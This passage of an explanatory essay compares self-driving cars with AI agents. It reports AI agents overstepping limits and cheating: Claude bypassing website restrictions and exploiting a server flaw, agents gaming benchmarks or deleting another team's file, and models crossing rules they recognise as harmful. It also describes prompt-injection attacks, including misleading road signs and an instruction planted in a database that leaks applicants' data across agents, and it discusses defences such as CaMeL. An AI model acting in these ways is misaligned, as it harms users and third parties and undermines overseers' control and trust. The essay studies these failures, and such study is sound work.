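Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, remove that limit. Developers want to use them in cars partly because they can interpret unusual scenes, such as a handwritten notice that a bridge is closed. But the ability to read signs also lets attackers mislead the models with text. Burbano and colleagues designed written signs to misdirect vehicles and drones that such models control. At their most effective, the signs worked 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about the scene before it acts, and at least 87% of the time on a real robotic vehicle.

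These rates are for signs whose wording and appearance the researchers had optimised by computer, and an improvised sign would probably work less often. Two plain signs with words to the effect of "carry on" failed to make DriveLM drive on while pedestrians were crossing, but one of them succeeded after the researchers changed only its appearance. A test in which the car ignores a sign is therefore weak evidence that it would ignore the same message in another form.

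Engineers also cannot make the car ignore all written signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". It might direct traffic around a roadblock, point to a car park or lure the vehicle off a cliff. They tested seven vision-language models in agents that encountered both helpful and misleading signs, mainly in photo editing and household robotics. Models that could read the words perfectly well often used them in under 10% of decisions. Models with better spatial perception responded to signs more, but they followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

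Chang and colleagues also tried six existing defences, which made the agents miss too many useful signs. Their own design separates perception from decision-making and checks whether a sign is reliable before the agent acts on it. It kept more than 95% of the helpful signs and let about 3% of the misleading ones succeed. The models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current, so the exact rates may differ for newer models, but even a better model would still have to decide whether to obey a sign.

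The road-sign case shows that the important difference is between a fixed vocabulary and open language, and engineers can build a car or an agent around either one. The accounts office could accept invoices only as electronic forms with fields for the amount, account number and reference. A false number could still get through, but the form would have no field for an order to forward the office's mail. The office could no longer process an e-mail such as "please deduct the two chairs we took back", which is the kind of message that makes a language model useful.

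### How often injections succeed

Injection rates are hard to interpret without knowing the type of interface, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives all three. Most of its tests measure the effect of detectors that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser safeguards also include a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. The numbers in brackets in the table refer to scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

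| Interface | Attempts allowed | Success rate, safeguards off | Success rate, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Graphical desktop | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) |
| Web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |

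The invoice agent calls its tools directly, without a screen or browser. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan covers this kind of agent. With 15 attempts and no injection detectors, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.0% of cases for direct tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for the graphical desktop, or 1.0% overall. The lowest rate among other companies' models was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

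Those low figures come from a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks. They probably understate the risk from a determined attacker because, as Anthropic warns, a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The coding tests in the table probably overstate that risk. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then used for the test, but a real attacker seldom knows the target so well, and 200 attempts would probably attract attention.

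Attack success rates also vary widely between tasks, so a company can't assume the average applies to its own. The earlier coding attacker failed to break nine of the 40 scenarios in 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, it would almost certainly have broken all 40.

The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through the older model rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the filter doesn't choose requests at random and may have diverted the most effective attacks. Users get both models, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them.

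The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 depended heavily on the attacker. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, both with safeguards off and with some requests again going to the older model. Under Ye and colleagues' account, we would expect a jump this large if the model mainly recognises familiar attacks, although the test didn't examine its internal representations.

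OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The percentages here describe earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Anthropic announced its newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026).

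Comparisons of how well interfaces resist attacks can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Seven months later, the graphical desktop was among the safest interfaces in Anthropic's tests, and coding was the weakest. Both the attackers and the models had changed, so the reversal reflects differences between the tests as much as differences between the interfaces.

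### How CaMeL separates reading from planning

Training and detectors make a successful injection less likely, but they don't limit what it can do once it succeeds. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does set a limit. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it builds on an earlier proposal to divide the agent between two language models. One of them plans the actions but never sees outside material. The other reads that material but has no tools. For the invoice, the process would go like this:

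1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's e-mail, extracts the amount, account number and reference, and submits a payment with those values.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the mailbox tool returns the e-mail, the software stores the text in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
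3. The reading model receives the e-mail and extracts the three values.
4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it. If the program combines two values, the result inherits both records.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the values and their records against the office's security policy. The policy might, for example, allow payments only to accounts in the supplier register.

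If the e-mail contains an order to forward the office's correspondence, the reading model may well return nonsense instead of an account number. But the program has no step that forwards mail, and nothing in the e-mail can add one, so the correspondence won't be forwarded even if neither model detects the attack.

The program can contain branches, and outside data may determine which one runs. It could, for example, pay the invoice if the amount matches the approved 1,840 euros and otherwise stop. Similarly, a pedestrian's movements determine whether Autoware's crossing module stops the car or lets it drive on, but they cannot add a new manoeuvre to the module. In this respect CaMeL makes an agent more like a traditional self-driving car.

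The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the e-mail, so it must anticipate what the e-mail might contain. That works for an invoice but works badly for a request such as "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", where the right steps depend on the message. Someone also has to write the security policies, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate payments. Even so, Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest in earlier tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. In those tests, CaMeL was much more secure than methods that mark the untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it or restrict the available tools.

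The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, not whether the data is true. If a fraudster has changed the account number in the e-mail, the program will extract the false number and submit the payment. Only the policy check can stop the payment, and only if the office has a reliable register to check against. An attacker can also make the program take one of its existing branches, or put false statements into a summary that the employee will read.

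The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. Each used CaMeL, with no additional security policies. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to also send job applicants' details to an outside address. The user then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of those details. The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator's program included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address.

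Every agent had followed its own plan, but the applicants' data still leaked. The researchers also show that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, the guarantee fails in any system where one agent uses another as a tool and at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for values from outside material. The receiving agent's planning model can't read the values in the second channel. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with the two channels. Individual CaMeL therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but it didn't stop the one that the researchers designed to cross between agents. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the two channels, though only modestly fewer with the strongest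 models.

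## Separate modules or one learned model

CaMeL divides an agent's processing between two language models so that engineers can limit what each one does. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have mostly moved from a pipeline of separate components to a single trained network. A comparison between an agent's processing and a car's therefore has to specify whether the car uses separate components or a single network.

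### What a pipeline gains and loses

A pipeline's interfaces let engineers test one component at a time. They can run the perception software on recorded sensor data, count the pedestrians it misses and install a better version without rewriting the planner. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the modular design makes debugging easier and lets engineers target improvements and replace parts independently.

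The same interfaces discard information. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. At the pedestrian crossing, the camera image may show the pedestrian looking at a phone or waving the car through, but the object list has no field for these details, so the planner can't take either into account.

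Each component also has its own objective. Engineers tune a detector to score well at detection, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such scores may have little to do with planning. A simple score treats missing a pedestrian behind a fence 80 metres away the same as missing one stepping off the kerb in front of the car. A new detector could therefore score higher and still make the car less safe.

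*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors can also compound from stage to stage. Suppose perception, prediction and planning each handle 99% of scenes correctly, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the plan. The car then plans correctly in about 97% of scenes (0.99³).

### Training the whole system at once

End-to-end training gives every part the same objective. Suppose perception software with adjustable parameters θ turns sensor data into an intermediate result z, and planning software turns z into a path a. A loss L measures how far that path is from a good one, such as the path a skilled human drove. In a modular system, engineers adjust θ to improve detection. In an end-to-end system, training adjusts θ to reduce L itself, using the chain rule:

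∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

Training uses the formula to trace an error in the path back through the planner to perception. If paths go wrong because z omits where pedestrians are looking, training can change θ until z includes that information, without an engineer adding a field. But z is now a long list of numbers whose meanings no one specified, so an engineer who wants to know whether the car detected a pedestrian has no entry to look up.

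Tesla switched from separate modules to one learned model in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software uses one network for everything from camera input to vehicle control, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

Joint training also has faults. A recorded drive shows only what one driver did, so a network that copies it may not learn to recover after drifting off the recorded path. Guan and colleagues also warn that a network can rely too much on the car's own motion and too little on the cameras. A car that is already slowing down will usually keep slowing down, so this shortcut can work well on recorded drives but fail when something unexpected appears.

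Guan and colleagues argue that engineers should ask which interfaces must stay fixed for safety and debugging, rather than just choosing between modular and end-to-end designs. A network can list objects only during training, to improve its internal representations, or it can also list them on the road, where other software can check them. Most recent research systems output a path instead of a steering angle because software can check a path for collisions before the car follows it.

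### Waymo's combined design

Waymo trains its system as a whole but keeps some of the pipeline's readable results. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes the design.

Two components interpret the sensor data. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and is fast enough for immediate reactions. The driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini, uses camera images to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may detect enough room to pass, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Both components feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

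The components exchange embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers like z, and training can adjust all the components together. The system also produces explicit representations of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. Waymo uses these in simulation and training. On the road, a separate validation layer uses them to check the car's plans before the car follows them. The full models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones with a similar structure to reproduce their behaviour.

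Waymo's August 2026 update, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, explains why the company rejects both extremes. The industry's early reliance on specialised modules produced "modular spaghetti" that is impossible to maintain at scale, while a network that turns pixels directly into steering can fail in ways that are hard to explain. Waymo also reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so they supply hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean, and the faster component handles immediate control.

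The explicit object list is more useful for checking a trajectory than for explaining it. In a strict pipeline, if the list is correct when the car makes a mistake, the fault is in a later stage. Waymo's decoder also receives embeddings, so the car might brake at an empty crossing because of something in them that isn't in the list. But software can still use the list to detect a trajectory that passes too close to a pedestrian, even if the listed objects didn't influence that trajectory.

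### Wayve's case for fewer interfaces

Wayve, which supplies driving software to carmakers, wants less hand-built structure. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued in Sequoia Capital's autumn 2025 podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that driving is a problem of generalisation because every trip includes something new. He said that a system that depends on hand-designed interfaces and detailed maps takes longer to move to a new city. He gave the example of Tokyo, where Wayve showed journalists a Nissan driving with its software four months after the company first drove there.

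Kendall also rejected two common objections. Kendall called it "naive" to expect engineers to trace a complex machine's behaviour to a single line of code or a single cause, and argued that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often produces "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity.

The Tokyo demonstration is good evidence of fast adaptation, but it can't show how often the car would crash without supervision. Waymo now trains its main components together, so Kendall's criticism of hybrids applies less to its design than to a car with two competing driving systems. Waymo and Wayve disagree less than you would think from their slogans, since Kendall accepts that more data alone won't remove a network's errors and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Comparing their road records can't settle the rest of the dispute, because Waymo relies on lidar and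 detailed maps, while Wayve can drive without either.

### Tool calls and plans written as code

A language model is closer to Wayve's network than to a pipeline. Training adjusts everything between the input text and the output text, and no component inside produces a list of facts for the next one. In the invoice task, an engineer who finds a payment of 18,400 euros instead of 1,840 needs other intermediate results to examine, such as the structured tool calls, plans written as code, and written reasoning that an agent can produce.

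A structured tool call records exactly what the model requested. Software can check that the tool exists, that the amount matches the approved one and that the account is in the supplier register. It can also search the e-mail for each value. The string "18,400" doesn't appear there, so the harness could stop the payment without knowing why the model produced the number.

Some bad calls are harder to detect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that responds to "request $30" by calling the tool that sends money, and another that pays overdue tickets because it assumes the user wants that. Comparing the call with the request exposes the first mistake. The second is less obvious because every field in the call may be valid even though the agent assumed something the user never said.

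The sequence of calls shows what the agent looked up before it acted, but not whether the information affected what it did. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks with serious consequences. Agents sometimes went ahead even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. So an agent that looks up the manager's approval and then pays might have paid even without that evidence. The study therefore draws conclusions only about the support visible in the log, not about what the model relied on.

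Plans written as code can come closer to the car's object list. Under CaMeL, the planning model might write this program for the invoice:

```
email = fetch_invoice_email(supplier)
amount, account, reference = read_invoice(email)
if amount == 1840:
    pay(account, amount, reference)
```

An inspector can confirm before the program runs that it will pay only if the amount is 1,840, because ordinary software executes it line by line. A plan in prose doesn't guarantee this, since the model can write "check the amount first" and then not do it. The inspector can also use the program to find where an error occurred. If `amount` contains 18,400, the reading model got the number wrong. If it contains 1,840 but the payment service received something else, the error came later. The code doesn't show why the planning model chose these steps, or how the reading model arrived at its number.

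### Whether written reasoning changes the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it reads like an explanation of the decision. This explanation can help an inspector only if the action depends on it.

Some driving models also write a sentence, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian", before they output a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited these sentences in four models while keeping the camera images the same. A model might react to any change in wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

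effect of meaning = shift in path after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

Changing the meaning of the written decision in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 shifted the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did. This was about a fifth of the 3.28-metre shift from blanking the cameras. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changes in meaning averaged only 3% of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged 16%. These two models appear to need some text in that position, but its content hardly matters.

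The researchers also checked whether each model's path matched its unedited reasoning when that reasoning included a move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. This measure may understate how well Alpamayo's paths match its reasoning, which often describes small nudges within a lane. A car that nudges right on a road that bends left would still end up on the left.

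The words AutoVLA generates nearly always agree with the path it plans, but changing the words barely changes the path. One likely reason is that both follow the driving instruction in the model's input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can give an explanation perfectly consistent with a decision it reached another way. In the paper's comparison of two Alpamayo versions on 200 scenes, further training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

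Experiments with language-model agents have found a much stronger dependence. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had small Qwen models move files without touching locked ones. The agent was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed but not whether it was now open or shut, so it had to work that out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. When given reasoning written for a history in which one lock was in the opposite state, the agent followed that reasoning over its own history. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, likewise found that agents in simple grid worlds acted on reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

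Task difficulty may explain much of the difference. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The school mathematics test used a different type of error from the other two, but the same kind of numerical error led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. Although these are small, older models, the pattern fits the other experiments, since a clear camera image may be enough to determine a path, while several lock changes are hard to track without writing them down.

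Models also differ in how often their answers need a given reasoning step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that the figure was under 18% on sentiment and mathematics questions for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason, it was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks.

This makes it harder for the engineer to find the cause of the wrong payment. Copying an amount from an e-mail is easy, so the model may not need its written reasoning to do it. If the reasoning contains "the total is 18,400", the model may have misread the e-mail, but that sentence may also have had no effect on the payment.

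### Mistakes and omissions in the reasoning

An agent can carry out its stated decision even when that decision contradicts its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state their chances of winning, the rule they were applying and their decision on separate labelled lines. Their actions contradicted the stated decision only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time, but the decision often broke the stated rule. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and its rule was to raise above about 22%, but it only called. Such lapses made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify for Haiku, and 99.5% of these lapses were too cautious.

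The labelled lines are useful in themselves. When Wang used a simple program to find the decision in free text, the mismatch between words and actions appeared to be 22% to 26%, mostly because the program mistook options the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. The invoice agent could write the amount in the e-mail, the approved amount and its decision on separate labelled lines, and ordinary code could compare them. The code would catch a contradiction between the lines, but not a misreading repeated on every line.

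Reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in the question. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models mentioned hints in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, although they nearly always confirmed afterwards that they had noticed the hints. The count includes any hints that had no effect on the answer, so the rate of misleading omissions may be lower than 79.3%.

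Reading a model's reasoning carefully won't reliably identify the steps that mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, estimated by rerunning the model many times from that point. In one geometry problem, two steps began by suggesting there might be an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

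A more dependable method is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this for unexpected behaviour in language models in *Would this change your answer?*. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. After the investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars. The accounts office could do the same with a copy of the e-mail and a dummy payment service. If writing "1840" instead of "1,840.00" removes the error, the number's format probably caused it, whatever the model's reasoning contained.

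### Cummings's 2023 argument

In 2023, Missy Cummings, an automation expert who had recently advised the US road-safety agency, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars and language models fail in similar ways because they work similarly. She wrote that both use statistics to guess the next word or steering input, without understanding the situation. She concluded that their failures are hard to predict and that neither can judge when it has too little information.

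Self-driving cars and AI agents have more in common now than they did in 2023, when most self-driving software still combined learned perception with a good deal of hand-written planning. Since then, Tesla has replaced its hand-written rules with a neural network, and Waymo has added a vision-language model. AutoVLA generates the car's path one token at a time, as a language model generates words.

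Some agent failures also closely resemble Cummings's cases. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus because its software predicted the bus's position using an ordinary bus's dimensions and rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly. Mouseli and Moayedi found agents relying on similarly outdated expectations. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved a file in 31 of 75 cases where an earlier note described it as unlocked but a later message announced a change. Gemma's error with "max" and "min" supports Cummings's observation that small changes in wording can change a model's output.

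These systems can sometimes recognise when they lack information, contrary to the stronger claim. In the same test, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning checked the file's status before acting in 36 of 75 cases. *From Evidence to Action* found that agents still act without decisive evidence, but this fault is frequent rather than unavoidable. Some of their errors are also predictable. Haiku's poker mistakes were so consistently cautious that adding one instruction, to apply the rule mechanically, halved them.

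Cummings also doubted that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers, because complex software always contains errors. By December 2025, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver and reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. A system that relies on statistical guessing can evidently have a good safety record. But Waymo's cars also have several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and separate checks on their plans, and many agents have nothing comparable around the model.

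## How an agent interprets instructions and chooses means

Waymo can check every path its cars plan because its engineers know in advance what makes a path bad. A path that passes too close to a pedestrian, for example, is bad on every trip. A robotaxi's one task is to take people to a destination, and traffic law sets most of the rules for doing it. An agent, by contrast, receives its task at run time, often in a sentence or two that leaves out most of the limits on how to carry it out.

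### One request, several means

The employee in the accounts office asked the agent to pay an approved invoice for 1,840 euros. Suppose the payment service rejects the order because any payment above 1,500 euros needs a second person's approval. The employee didn't mention this, and the agent could still get the money to the supplier in at least four ways:

- ask the employee to find a second approver, and wait;
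- submit two payments of 920 euros;
- approve the payment itself with a manager's password from an old e-mail;
- raise the limit in the payment service's settings, if its permissions allow that.

All four options pay the invoice in full, but only asking is clearly acceptable. The two smaller payments are the hardest to judge, because each obeys the wording of the limit but together they defeat its purpose of having two people review large payments. Yet the same two payments might be proper if the supplier had asked for two instalments. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs to know why the office has the limit.

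An agent can also infer too many limits. The employee didn't mention the mailbox either, but an agent that asked permission to open it, and again to copy the account number, would save no time. Users expect an agent to fill most gaps in a request and recognise the few it should leave to them.

### The argument for a difference in kind

Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare agents to the genies of folk tales, which grant a wish exactly as worded. One of their cases is an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They argue that nobody can state in advance all the restrictions that a request implies. Applied to the comparison with cars, the argument has three premises:

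1. Engineers know a car's task when they build it, but users give an agent its task at run time.
2. Traffic law and the vehicle's controls limit how a car can do its task, but nobody can list every acceptable way of carrying out an arbitrary request.
3. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, and work can pass the check without being what the user wanted.

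If all this is true, engineers can predict little about the means an agent will choose on a new task from its good results on known ones. They then couldn't make agents safe just by borrowing the car industry's tests and rules.

How much an agent's task varies depends on the company that deploys it. An agent that only pays approved invoices has a task nearly as fixed as a car's. Traffic law is also less complete than the argument implies, since a driver may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. Raghavan and Schneier trace the problem to human language and society, and they write that people deal with it by using judgement, a skill AI does not yet have. The evidence from the newest models is more mixed.

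### Safety on unfamiliar tasks

An agent may learn to do new tasks well but still do them unsafely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* whether this happens because of poor training or because safety is inherently harder to transfer.

A quadcopter that ignores safety can fly straight to its target, and moving the target half a metre barely changes the flight. If it has to avoid a forbidden block in the way, the same move may switch the best route from one side of the block to the other. A system that learned from a few example targets has to estimate the route for the others, and it will estimate badly where the best route changes abruptly.

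Slutzky and colleagues proved a related result for a simpler machine, whose next state is a weighted sum of its present state, the command and a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the cost of each kind of deviation, and K(Q) is the best controller for that task. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the controller can change when the task changes:

Lip(K) = largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

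They compared a controller that performs best on average with a safe one that performs best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Under certain conditions, the two constants satisfy

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe)

In the simplest case, the state is a single number, and one unit of command moves it by one unit and carries a penalty of one unit. Then c = 1/(6a), where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains at the next step. If a is 0.05, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. If a is 0.2, c is only 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, however, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even for systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

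The researchers then trained systems to imitate a teacher that either followed safety requirements or ignored them. The errors in this table measure how far each system's actions were from the teacher's, and they can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
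| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer-records agent | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer-records agent | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-records agent was a small Llama model, with about a billion parameters, trained to imitate GPT-5.2. Its safety rules included warning the user about an invalid e-mail address before going on. It copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new ones its error was 53% higher with the safe teacher. The study tested only imitation, and a larger model or one that learned by trying tasks itself might do better.

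The result also applies to vehicles. The quadcopter's tasks, like a car's, differed only in destination, and safety still transferred badly. But much of safe driving is the same for every destination, an advantage that doesn't come from the theorem. A car brakes for a pedestrian the same way whether it is going to the airport or the station. An office agent may need a different precaution for each kind of task.

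### Improper means on real websites and in tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of improper action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The last case closely resembles splitting a payment, because the agent met a limit and found a version of the request that the limit didn't catch.

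Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In the earlier incidents, the models chose harmful means but, according to Anthropic, never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

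Misunderstanding doesn't explain every such choice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Claude Mythos 5 often took harmful actions in replays of a security test, even where it said, when asked directly, that they would harm real people. An agent can therefore recognise a limit and still cross it, so teaching it to interpret requests better won't be enough.

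Tests are needed to show how common the behaviour is, because nobody counts uneventful runs the way they count incidents. Many tests measure reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it also covers crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

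The table shows seven of the tracker's rates. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
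| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest cheating rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't yet grasp what a request leaves unsaid. All seven agents are language models that take open-ended instructions, so those features alone don't make an agent cheat half the time. But these rates are averages. A rate of 8.0% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, the accounts office would need to know whether its work resembled either of those two scenarios.

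Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In July 2026, AISI published tests in which cheating meant going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The five models attempted it in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the researchers asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

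In ordinary use, people complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that game a test. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports from users, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, and rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that did exactly what they asked, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave.

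### Whether a list of prohibitions helps

If agents use improper means because nobody has listed them, an obvious remedy is to list some. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tried this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, running each model on each task under three prompts. One did not mention cheating, one told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer online, and one listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

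With the plain prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large improvement for a few lines of text. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the prompt increased cheating in four. The remaining cheating relied less on web searches and more on probing the software that ran the test. Security tasks may encourage this behaviour more than office work does, since they test the ability to get around barriers.

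In the accounts office, a rule against splitting payments would probably prevent most split payments, but it wouldn't cover using the manager's password. Stating the purpose, that a second person must look at every purchase above 1,500 euros, covers both. But the agent then has to work out what the purpose implies, and the list of rules was meant to replace that judgement.

### What training rewards

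A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

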